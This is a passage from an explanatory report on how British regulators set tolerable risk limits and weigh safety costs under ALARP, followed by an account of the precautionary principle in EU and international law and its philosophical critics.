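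The slope expresses how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill between 500 and 5,000 people at a plant exactly on the line would cause as many deaths a year, on average, as accidents that kill between 50 and 500, so the regulator counts each death equally whatever the size of the accident. With a slope of −2, the larger accidents may cause only a tenth as many deaths on average as the smaller ones, so the regulator gives large accidents extra weight beyond the number of people they kill.

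There are good arguments for some aversion to disasters. A disaster can reduce public trust, force towns to evacuate and contaminate land, and a count of deaths leaves out these harms. But a regulator that strongly favours preventing disasters may save fewer lives than if it had spent the same money on preventing ordinary accidents. The transport committee made no adjustment for aversion. HSE later told its chemical inspectors to rely mainly on the average number of deaths a year, because research had questioned including aversion in the calculations.

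A steep slope also requires precise estimates of very rare events. Nobody can check from experience whether an accident has a chance of 1 in 250 million a year. HSE warned against taking literally even a calculated risk of 1 in a million at a nuclear plant, because nobody can be certain that the assessors have thought of everything.

The British limit also had less force than its wording suggests. The guidance for chemical sites used the term "uncomfortably high" for the top region of purely societal risks, where a plant threatens many people but each of them only slightly. According to the guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in these risks. Inspectors instead looked for cheap improvements that the operator would make voluntarily, and hoped for safer replacements when the equipment wore out.

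### Who decides what is tolerable

HSE ended the 1992 document by leaving Parliament and the public to decide whether Britain should have nuclear power, weighing the benefits against the risks HSE had described. It also wrote that experts alone should not judge whether a risk is tolerable, because the people who bear the risk are entitled to a say.

In practice, HSE sets the numerical limits as its own policy, while Parliament passed the Act that requires firms to do what is reasonably practicable. HSE says in its current account of how it regulates that it advises ministers on changes to the law and consults businesses, unions and others about them. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed in 2025 that the government set the national standard of tolerable risk, which would give ministers more control over the limits.

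Limiting the risk from each plant may leave the total risk from many plants without a limit. If each of 20 plants had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance of a major accident at any of them would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought a limit for a programme too difficult to specify, because the risks of future designs were unknown and companies would propose stations one at a time. It decided to apply a limit to each plant instead. HSE accepted that the country could tolerate only a limited number of reactors, but did not say how many.

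### Whether people agreed to the risks

HSE based its limits largely on risks that people already bore, but people can bear a risk without agreeing to it. A coal miner in the 1980s may have had no other job within reach, and may never have seen an estimate of his chance of dying. He put up with the danger in his circumstances, but that does not show that he thought it fair, or that it is acceptable for an employer elsewhere to expose other workers to as much risk.

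The objection is stronger for the public. People run the risk of dying in traffic, which HSE uses for comparison, partly by choice and for their own benefit, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant have its risk imposed on them. Dividing the workers' limit by ten makes some allowance for this, but if the workers never agreed to their limit, a limit derived from it has no basis in agreement either. At Canvey Island, ministers who were not exposed to the risk judged it tolerable.

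HSE can answer that it opened the limits to public criticism. It published the comments on its 1988 document, and Barnes examined the document closely at his inquiry. HSE received more than 150 responses to the draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people* and reported that most were favourable and that none identified an area where the tolerability criteria would cause difficulties. This is weak evidence of consent, because many of the responses combined the views of several interested parties, and people who respond to a consultation are not a representative sample of those at risk.

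ALARP offers a better answer to the objection that the limit was never agreed. A firm must still take every reasonably practicable precaution when the risk is below 1 in 1,000, so the limits do not entitle it to expose anyone to that much risk. Good precautions, where they exist, provide most of a worker's actual protection, so the lack of agreement matters less. But if such precautions are lacking or very expensive, the limit may be all that protects people, and the objection applies in full.

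A limit taken from existing risks can also go out of date. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because substantial groups of workers faced about that much risk in the 1980s. If those jobs have since become safer, the same method would now give a lower number. HSE kept the figure in 2001, although it reported that risks in most British industries were much lower.

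## How cost is weighed against risk

Good practice or a rough comparison often settles whether a further precaution is reasonably practicable. For a major hazard with no settled practice, the firm may need a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both sides in money. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for its inspectors, gives the test of gross disproportion as a ratio. The firm may refuse a measure if

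cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the firm may refuse. For a single type of accident, the benefit is

fall in yearly probability × harm avoided, in money × years of operation

If a measure makes several kinds of accident less likely, the firm must add up the benefits for all of them.

### The value of preventing a fatality

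To include deaths in this formula, British analysts use the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). In 2001, HSE used a VPF of about £1 million, which it took from the government department that appraised new road schemes.

The VPF measures what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. HSE explained that a VPF of £1 million means that cutting someone's chance of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to the average person. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for that reduction, they would pay £1 million in total and, on average, one fewer of them would die, though nobody could know in advance whose life would be saved.

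The VPF is therefore not the price of a person's life. Someone who would pay £10 to avoid a tiny risk would not agree to die for £1 million, and HSE does not treat the VPF as the value that society or a court would put on a real person's life. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff notes that many people still find the method "astonishingly cold and heartless" because it appears to put a financial value on life.

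HSE doubles the figure for deaths from cancer because it believes people would pay more to avoid them. For injuries, it often sets a value by comparing how people rate the risk of the injury with how they rate the risk of death.

The latest figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, for 2024/25. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output, healthcare and legal work. Not all firms use this figure. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, adjusts the 2001 figure for retail price inflation to about £2.5 million, which it treats as a minimum.

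### How large the factor should be

HSE has no algorithm for gross disproportion and judges each case separately, but it has rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards a similar scale. The disproportion factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region. It rises to at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region, and inspectors use professional judgement in between. HSE warns them that a factor of 2 may not differ significantly from 1 once they allow for errors in the estimates. Dropping the word "gross" from "gross disproportion", as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted, would leave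 much less reason for any factor above 1.

With a factor of 10 and the current value, a firm may have to spend up to £22.6 million for each death it prevents.

UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 unless a company has already set its own, and illustrates the calculation with invented figures for two pipelines. It divides the yearly cost of each measure by the number of casualties the measure would prevent each year, then divides the result by the VPF. On a suburban pipeline, extra patrols cost 4.1 times their benefit and protective slabs over the pipe cost 3.4 times theirs. Both ratios are below 10, so the operator has not yet made the risk ALARP. On a rural pipeline, replacing 300 metres with thicker pipe costs 24.9 times its benefit, so the operator may refuse to do it.

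For slabs on the rural pipeline, the ratio of cost to safety benefit is 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions lean towards safety before deciding. The check matters because raising the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) from £2.5 million to £2.54 million would bring the ratio below 10.

### A plant that might explode

HSE's checklist uses the example of a chemical plant to work out how much a company should be willing to spend to eliminate a risk. A process at the plant could explode, which would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has an estimated lifetime of 25 years.

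HSE's example uses 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for a death. The current value for a death is 1.69 times as high. HSE now classifies injuries by days off work, so its new injury values do not match the groups in the example. The table below therefore multiplies the 2003 injury values by 1.69 as well.

| Harm | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £2,264,000 | £45.3 million |
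| Permanent injuries | 40 | £351,000 | £14.0 million |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £34,700 | £3.5 million |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £510 | £0.1 million |
| All | | | £62.9 million |

Multiplying £62.9 million by 1 in 100,000 gives a benefit of £629 a year, or about £15,700 over 25 years. HSE calculated a total of £9,283 using 2003 values.

HSE expects the factor to reflect how many people the explosion would harm, but thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £157,000. The company has to justify using a smaller factor. Although the explosion would kill 20 people, the sum is no higher because the chance of an explosion in 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000.

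The example counts only deaths and injuries. A real analysis would add benefits such as avoiding an evacuation or a clean-up. It would also subtract from the cost any money the measure saves the company. If the explosion would destroy equipment worth £100 million, the expected saving over 25 years is £25,000, more than the total value of the casualties avoided. HSE does not multiply such savings by the disproportion factor, and it does not require a company to count damage to its reputation or share price, although these often influence the decision.

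The result changes greatly with the probability and the factor:

| Yearly chance of explosion | Benefit over 25 years | Spending limit, factor of 2 | Spending limit, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £1,570 | £3,140 | £15,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £15,700 | £31,400 | £157,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £157,000 | £314,000 | £1.57 million |

Suppose a £200,000 redesign would remove the risk. If the estimated risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the redesign costs 12.7 times its benefit, and the company could argue for refusing it even with a disproportion factor of 10. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the redesign costs only 1.3 times its benefit, and the company would have to go ahead even with a disproportion factor of 2. HSE tells its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so competent analysts could reach either answer.

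The two inputs also tend to move together, because HSE wants a larger factor where the risk is higher. An analyst who thinks the explosion very unlikely may also choose a factor of 2 and get a limit of £3,140, while a more pessimistic one may choose 10 and get £1.57 million, 500 times as much.

HSE partly addresses this by requiring a sensitivity analysis, in which the firm varies its assumptions and reports how the result changes. It warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin, HSE does not find a refusal compelling unless the firm has used the most cautious value. A ratio of 12.7 against a factor of 10 would therefore not justify rejecting the redesign. The company would need a ratio above 30, or proof that its estimates were already cautious.

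### Costs and lives in later years

The calculations so far count a death prevented in 25 years the same as one prevented next year. HSE also allows firms to discount, which means giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. It sets the rate at 3.5% a year for costs and at an effective 1.5% for safety benefits.

HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) breaks the 3.5% into 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 1% for unpredictable events that could upset any plan, and 2% because the Treasury expects people to be richer in future. The Treasury leaves out the 2% for effects on life and health, leaving 1.5%, because an extra year of life, unlike an extra pound, is not worth less to a richer person. HSE reaches the same rate by assuming that the VPF rises by about 2% a year with incomes, which offsets most of the 3.5%.

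The plant's £629 a year is worth about £13,000 over 25 years when discounted at 1.5%, and £10,400 at 3.5%. Without discounting, it would be worth £15,700.

Using two discount rates favours measures with costs spread over many years. A safety system at the plant might cost nothing to install and £6,500 a year to run. Without discounting, it would cost £162,500 over 25 years, just above the limit of £157,000. With discounting, the cost falls to about £107,000 and the limit to about £130,000, so the company would have to adopt it. HSE therefore requires a firm with large future costs to check whether discounting would reverse a close decision.

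The difference grows with time. Under the Treasury's guidance, a health benefit 50 years away counts for about half its value and an ordinary benefit for about a fifth. HSE regards discounting over more than 50 years as problematic, and treats with caution any refusal of a safety measure that depends on it.

The general rate is changing. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 3% for nearly all projects, including health. It proposed dropping the separate health rate and instead increasing the money value of health each year, by default about 2%. This would leave an effective discount rate of about 1% for health, so future lives would count for slightly more than they do now. The report proposed 1.5% for programmes that protect society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparation, because these bring the greatest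 benefit when people are worst off.

The Treasury said in September that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The University of York (2026) gives the new headline rate as 3%.

### The dispute over the VPF

Critics of the VPF think it rests on too little evidence. They trace the British figure to a 1997 survey of 167 people and reject how its researchers turned the answers into a value for preventing a death. In 2017, some critics argued for a value of £16 million to £22 million, around ten times the £1.83 million then in use. Some prefer the J-value method, which uses actuarial and economic data instead of opinions. This method still depends on an assumption about how much income people would give up for a longer life, although its supporters call it objective.

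*Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport research company TRL, reports that Britain has not changed its method for measuring willingness to pay since 1997, or its method for lost output since 1993.

HSE's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* examines a conflict that a larger survey would not settle, between using a constant value for each death prevented and a constant value for each year of life gained. If every death counts equally, saving someone aged 80 is worth as much as saving someone aged 20, but if every year counts equally, saving the younger person is worth much more because they have far more years to live.

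The Department for Transport was asked in Parliament about raising the figure for road projects. It replied that a cross-government group was already keeping the figure under review and planning to follow up the scoping study (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Transport*).

The stronger defence of present practice is that a common figure lets officials compare safety measures consistently. If one industry valued each death prevented at ten times as much as another, it could spend heavily to save one person while the other turned down cheap ways to save several. HSE also stresses that the VPF is only one consideration in a decision. With a disproportion factor of 10, a firm may already have to spend £22.6 million for each death it prevents, slightly more than the highest value the critics proposed. The dispute therefore matters most where the disproportion factor is low,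 or where a government body compares costs and benefits without one.

A higher VPF could still change decisions at high-risk sites, because the disproportion factor would multiply it too. In the plant example, a VPF ten times as high would raise the benefit from £15,700 to about £118,000. With a factor of 10, the spending limit would then be nearly £1.2 million.

### What the calculation cannot decide

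HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own as proof that a risk is ALARP. A firm cannot use one to avoid a specific legal duty, justify a risk in the unacceptable region or excuse evidently poor engineering. It also cannot use one to reject relevant good practice, unless it shows unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective. If comparable plants all fit a certain pressure-relief valve, the owner of the plant in the example could not leave it out just because it cost more than the analysis justified spending.

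These rules protect people where engineers have enough experience to have settled on good practice. They help less with rare disasters, where the calculation matters most and its probabilities are least reliable. Suppose that 100 identical plants each ran for 25 years. If the true chance of an explosion at each plant were 1 in 100,000 a year, there would be about a 98% chance of no explosion at any of them. If it were 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 78% chance of none. A record with no explosions would therefore do little to show which figure was right, though the amount the company had to spend would differ tenfold. The probability of an event with no precedent, such as human extinction, is even harder to estimate.

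The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its major-hazard inspectors to expect firms to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight if the uncertainty is large or the worst case would harm many people. It applies the precautionary principle when the evidence on a serious harm is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence.

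## The precautionary principle in law: what triggers it and what it permits

The precautionary principle began in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for planning ahead and providing for the future. Forests were deteriorating and the seas were becoming more polluted, and German lawmakers restricted some suspected pollutants before scientists could prove which substances were to blame. Pollutants that persist for decades keep building up while researchers look for proof, and the damage may be impossible to undo by the time they find it.

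### From the North Sea to the EU treaties

The European Commission traces the principle's first international recognition to the World Charter for Nature, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, people should not go ahead with an activity unless they fully understand the harm it might cause. The charter did not bind governments.

In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea declared that protecting the sea from the most dangerous substances might require controls before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they went further and committed to act against toxic substances that persist and build up in living things, even where no scientific evidence proved a link between emissions and effects.

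Most later treaties follow the wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and refers only to "cost-effective measures". Under this wording, a government cannot use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it can still refuse a measure for other reasons, such as that it costs too much for what it achieves. Rio also asks states to apply precaution according to their capabilities, so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

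Two treaties of the same year, on climate change and biological diversity, use similar wording. The climate treaty keeps the reference to cost-effectiveness, but the preamble to the biodiversity treaty leaves it out. A third treaty, the Paris Convention on the north-east Atlantic, requires governments to act. Under it, preventive measures "are to be taken" when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

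The best-known strong wording of the principle comes from a non-governmental document, the Wingspread Statement. Thirty-five scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on it in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread Statement says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It also says that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. It has no legal force, though campaigners often cite it.

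The two wordings lead to different results when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a firm wants to discharge a new chemical into a river, and five years of study fail to show whether it harms fish. Under the Rio wording, the government cannot use the uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it still has to decide whether any restriction is worth its cost. Under the Wingspread wording, the government should act because the firm has not shown that the chemical is safe.

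### Weak and strong versions

Each wording of the precautionary principle has four parts: a threat of harm, the state of knowledge about that threat, an action, and a rule on whether the action is permitted or required.

| Wording | Threat | State of knowledge | Action | Permitted or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Possible harm to nature | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed | Called for |
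| North Sea ministers, 1987 | Damage from the most dangerous substances | No absolutely clear evidence of a causal link | Control discharges | May be required |
| North Sea ministers, 1990 | Damage from persistent, toxic substances that accumulate | No evidence proving a causal link | Avoid the damage | Ministers commit to act |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | No full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Uncertainty does not excuse delay |
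| Paris Convention, 1992 | Hazards to health, marine life or other uses of the sea | Reasonable grounds for concern, no conclusive evidence | Preventive measures | Required |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal relationships not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent | Called for |
| Biosafety Protocol, 2000 | Harm from imported genetically modified organisms | Too little scientific information | Decide on the import, which can mean refusing it | Permitted |

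Changing any of the four parts makes the principle weaker or stronger. For example, the factory's new solvent might cause cancer, because it resembles a known carcinogen, and it might also cause a temporary skin rash. A rule that covers only serious or irreversible harm applies to the suspected cancers but not to the rash, while a rule that covers any harm applies to both.

The state of knowledge matters just as much. One authority might require a study in which the solvent caused tumours in animals, while another might accept the chemical resemblance as sufficient evidence. A third might act on the mere possibility of harm, but it could then act against every new substance, because nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.

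The action could be a warning label, a research programme, an exposure limit with a wide safety margin, a requirement to use the best sealed equipment on the market, or a ban until the maker proves the solvent safe. Finally, the rule may either permit or require the authority to act.

A weak version of the principle allows action under uncertainty and lets the authority weigh the cost. Strong versions demand action or proof of safety. Many legal texts fall between the two. The Paris Convention requires action, but only on reasonable grounds, and leaves the choice of measure open. The Biosafety Protocol doesn't require any restriction, but it allows one as drastic as refusing an import. Philosophers dispute whether the strongest versions can guide decisions, since a ban can also cause serious harm.

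### How the EU applies the principle

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the precautionary principle a basis of the EU's environmental policy. The provision, now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, does not define the principle, and the treaty mentions it only in connection with the environment.

The EU's courts extended the precautionary principle to health. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on exports of British beef, imposed because of BSE, or "mad cow disease". The court held that when a risk to human health is uncertain, EU institutions may act to protect people before the reality and seriousness of the risk are fully apparent. It reasoned that protecting health is an aim of environmental policy, and that the treaty requires environmental protection to be part of other policies.

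In April 1999, national ministers asked the Commission for clear guidelines. The Communication it issued in February 2000 was also meant to stop governments from using precaution as a disguise for protectionism. The Communication is guidance and does not change the law. But EU judges check whether an institution has followed the guidelines it published for itself, as the Court of First Instance held in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002).

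The procedure starts with a scientific assessment, in which experts identify what could cause the harm, work out how severe it is and how it varies with the dose, estimate how many people are exposed and how heavily, and combine these findings into an estimate of the risk. The European Commission wants them to attempt all four tasks before anyone decides to act, and to report how reliable their answers are.

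Experts already make cautious assumptions when they assess risk. If rats tolerate a daily dose of 100 milligrams of an additive per kilogram of body weight, toxicologists may set the limit for people at 1 milligram, in case people are more sensitive than rats and some people more sensitive than others. The Commission regards this as ordinary scientific prudence. The precautionary principle applies when the data cannot support even a cautious estimate, for example because scientists suspect a causal link but have not demonstrated it.

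The evidence must still show more than a hypothetical risk. The Court of First Instance held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture", and that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the claim that a risk exists. It pointed out that nobody can prove an antibiotic in animal feed carries no present or future risk, so an authority could ban any such antibiotic if a hypothetical danger were enough.

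Evidence above that minimum can be quite weak. An authority does not need proof of cause and effect, a known relationship between dose and harm, or a numerical probability of harm. It may even rely on a minority of scientists, if they are credible and reputable.

Scientists can describe the possible harm, but politicians then decide what level of risk society should accept, a choice the Commission calls "eminently political". The court said an authority may consider, among other things, how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. The treaty requires a high level of health protection, though not the highest technically possible.

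An authority that decides to act must choose a measure that meets five conditions, which also apply to risks that science understands well:

- The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the authority has chosen. The authority should consider milder options that protect people equally well, but a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- It must not discriminate, so the authority needs objective grounds for treating similar products differently.
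- It must be consistent with what the authority has done about similar risks, including those for which it has full data.
- It must take account of costs and benefits, which can include public acceptability as well as money, with more weight for health than for economic interests.
- It must be open to review, but it needs no fixed expiry date and can stay in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

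The proportionality condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the authority chooses the level of protection against which its measure is judged. An authority that accepts very little risk can therefore justify very strict measures. EU law also requires institutions to choose the least onerous suitable measure and to avoid disadvantages disproportionate to its aim. In farm policy, however, judges overturn a measure on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Under ALARP, by contrast, a firm can at least argue about the ratio of cost to benefit.

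Who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must produce evidence of safety before selling them, much as the Wingspread participants wanted for every threatening activity. For most other products, consumers and their associations must show the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex. An authority taking a precautionary measure can shift the burden to the producer, but must decide case by case.

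Some in industry have asked for a principle to balance precaution. In 2013 the European Risk Forum proposed an "innovation principle", under which officials would assess how each new policy or rule affects innovation. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that this principle, unlike precaution, has no basis in law. The OECD would rather have regulators ask how and under what conditions a technology should be used than simply whether to allow it, an approach the Communication already permits.

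### Pfizer v Council

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the court had to decide whether the EU could ban the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed against the advice of its own scientific committee. Pfizer was the drug's only producer in the world. Farmers had for years added small doses of antibiotics to feed because the animals grew faster and ate less before slaughter. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use to treat human infections.

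The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and that the resistance would pass to people, for instance through food. Streptogramins might then stop working in hospitals. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change.

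The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition disagreed with the ban. In July 1998 it concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Danish officials then submitted a study on live rats, which offered new evidence that resistance could move from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

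The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in animal feed in December 1998. It called the ban an interim precaution that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban while its case was pending. The court's president refused in June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health (*Press Release No 48/99*, 1999).

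The Council had some evidence when it acted. Scientists had warned about the practice since the 1970s, researchers had observed antibiotic resistance around the world, and the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the use of such antibiotics in feed, at once or gradually. But nobody had proved that antibiotics in feed led to resistance in people, according to *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), which reprints the court's press release. Nor did anyone know how often resistance passed from animals to people or how many patients it might harm.

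Pfizer argued that the Council was pursuing zero risk for political reasons. The court agreed that zero risk was not a lawful standard, but upheld the ban in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, cites three scientific studies that the court accepted as support for a possible link. The Council did not have to wait for more research, because a principle meant to prevent harm would be pointless if authorities could use it only after the harm occurred.

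The court also rejected Pfizer's arguments that resistance would do little damage:

- Pfizer said that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully. The court replied that the EU had to consider all its member states and the long term, since resistance is virtually irreversible.
- Pfizer said that doctors could turn to new antibiotics. The court thought it reasonable to keep as many effective antibiotics as possible.
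- Pfizer said that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weakened immune systems. The court considered the protection of those patients a legitimate aim.

The court held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because the committee's members have scientific expertise but are not politically accountable to voters. However, an institution that departs from such an opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The court found that the Council had done so, partly because it had relied mainly on points from the committee's own analysis.

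The court was more lenient about procedure. It said that institutions could act without a scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances, and that the committee's brief reply on the rat study did not count as an opinion. But it found the circumstances exceptional because the institutions already knew enough to assess the study themselves. In the companion case, brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the committee had given no opinion on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The court upheld the ban on that drug as well, accepting a general policy, based on research into similar drugs, of keeping antibiotics used in human medicine out of animal feed.

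Commentators disagreed about the ruling. The American law firm Keller & Heckman, in *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse*, treated it as a warning to exporters and linked it to the EU's refusal to approve new genetically modified crops. Segnana defended the court, arguing that scientists have no special authority to decide which uncertain risks a society should accept.

Segnana's defence is persuasive on who should decide, but the judgment gives little guidance on how large a risk must be to trigger the principle. The court defined risk in terms of probability and told authorities to set a critical threshold of probability and severity. In a case like this, nobody can calculate the probability, so nobody can check whether it exceeds the threshold. Judges can still check the quality of the evidence and of the authority's reasoning. Another authority with the same studies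 could probably have left virginiamycin on the market without breaking the law, because the principle allowed the ban but did not clearly require it.

### The dispute over international law

Treaties bind the states that join them. States are also bound by customary international law, the practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. If the precautionary principle is part of customary law, it can bind a state that has never signed a treaty containing it.

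The European Commission claimed in 2000 that the precautionary principle had become "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". The United States had already rejected this view in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It called precaution an "approach", which suggests a way of making policy rather than a binding rule. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the dispute in 1998 but declined to decide whether the principle was part of customary international law.

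The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows a limited form of precaution. Under Article 5.7, a country may provisionally restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Appellate Body has held that four conditions must all hold: the evidence is insufficient, the country bases the measure on the information available, it seeks better information, and it reviews the measure within a reasonable time. What counts as a reasonable time depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to obtain.

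Other international courts have given the principle some weight without fully settling its status. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making the approach part of customary international law. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting states' obligations.

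The variety of wordings makes it harder to establish a customary rule. The Biosafety Protocol permits states to refuse an import, while the Paris Convention requires them to act, so what states do under these treaties does not clearly support one common rule. The Rio wording has the widest support, but as custom it would mainly stop governments from citing uncertainty as a reason for delay. It would give only limited help to the argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI.

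Governments also cite texts on the precautionary principle outside the settings they were written for. In March 2024, the United Kingdom banned sandeel fishing in its North Sea waters off England and in all Scottish waters, and the EU challenged the ban under their trade agreement. The British government, though no longer bound by EU policy, submitted the Commission's Communication as one of its legal authorities. The tribunal ruled in April 2025 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *UK-Sandeel (The European Union v. The United Kingdom)*, 2025).

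## Whether the precautionary principle can guide decisions

Many critics of the precautionary principle think authorities cannot use it to choose between options, and the virginiamycin case partly supports them. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, groups the usual complaints under vagueness, incoherence and adverse effects, and argues that they do not justify abandoning the principle.

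Whether the precautionary principle can guide decisions depends partly on what people use it for. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) distinguishes three uses: choosing between actions, setting conditions on how officials make choices, and deciding what to believe. The most serious objections concern the first.

### Whether the principle forbids every option

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the principle but rejects versions that require regulation, or proof of safety, even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that such a rule forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk to health or the environment.

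Nuclear power is one of his examples. A government that keeps its reactors running risks an accident. If it closes them, the country will probably burn more coal or gas, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If it closes half of them, it takes some of both risks. A rule against creating any serious risk therefore excludes all three policies. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) mentions a similar problem with AI, where slowing research might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

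The philosopher Peterson (2007) applies the objection to medicine in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in a clinical trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London became critically ill after receiving a new antibody, TGN1412. A rule against potentially dangerous activities with poorly understood effects would have prevented their illness. It would also have stopped most other clinical trials, and doctors have no other way to find out whether a new drug is safe for people.

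Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains, so they notice the harm a new product might do and forget the harm it might prevent. They assume nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to those that don't, such as heat waves. They think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. They also consider one problem at a time, so they miss a regulation's side effects. Sunstein wants regulators to look at all the effects of a decision, but he doesn't propose a rival principle.

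These habits could also make people too careless, since a disaster that has never happened does not come easily to mind. Sunstein's psychological account therefore explains why someone might apply the principle selectively, but it does not show that their worry is mistaken.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring consistency, which means that an authority may not justify a precaution with a version of the principle that would also forbid it. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat.

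The consistency test works by making the trigger more specific. Suppose a government adopts the rule "restrict anything that might harm health". That rule applies both to running power stations and to closing them, since people may die in a power cut. If the government instead restricts only activities with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, the rule still covers greenhouse gas emissions. A moderate carbon tax would raise bills, and some people might lose their jobs, but it has no obvious route to catastrophe. The government can therefore use the narrower rule to justify the tax without contradicting itself.

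The narrower rule answers Sunstein's claim that a strong version of the principle must forbid everything. It helps less when both choices could plausibly end in catastrophe. If a reactor accident and severe climate change both count as catastrophes, the rule forbids both running the reactors and replacing them with coal. The government must either change the trigger or find another option, such as closing each reactor only when wind power can replace it. Critics can fairly object that whoever sets the trigger has already made much of the decision.

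Supporters can also point to a passage in the Wingspread Statement that comes after the sentences Sunstein quotes on precaution and the burden of proof. The passage, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". This is close to the broad view Sunstein recommends, though the statement does not explain how to choose between the alternatives.

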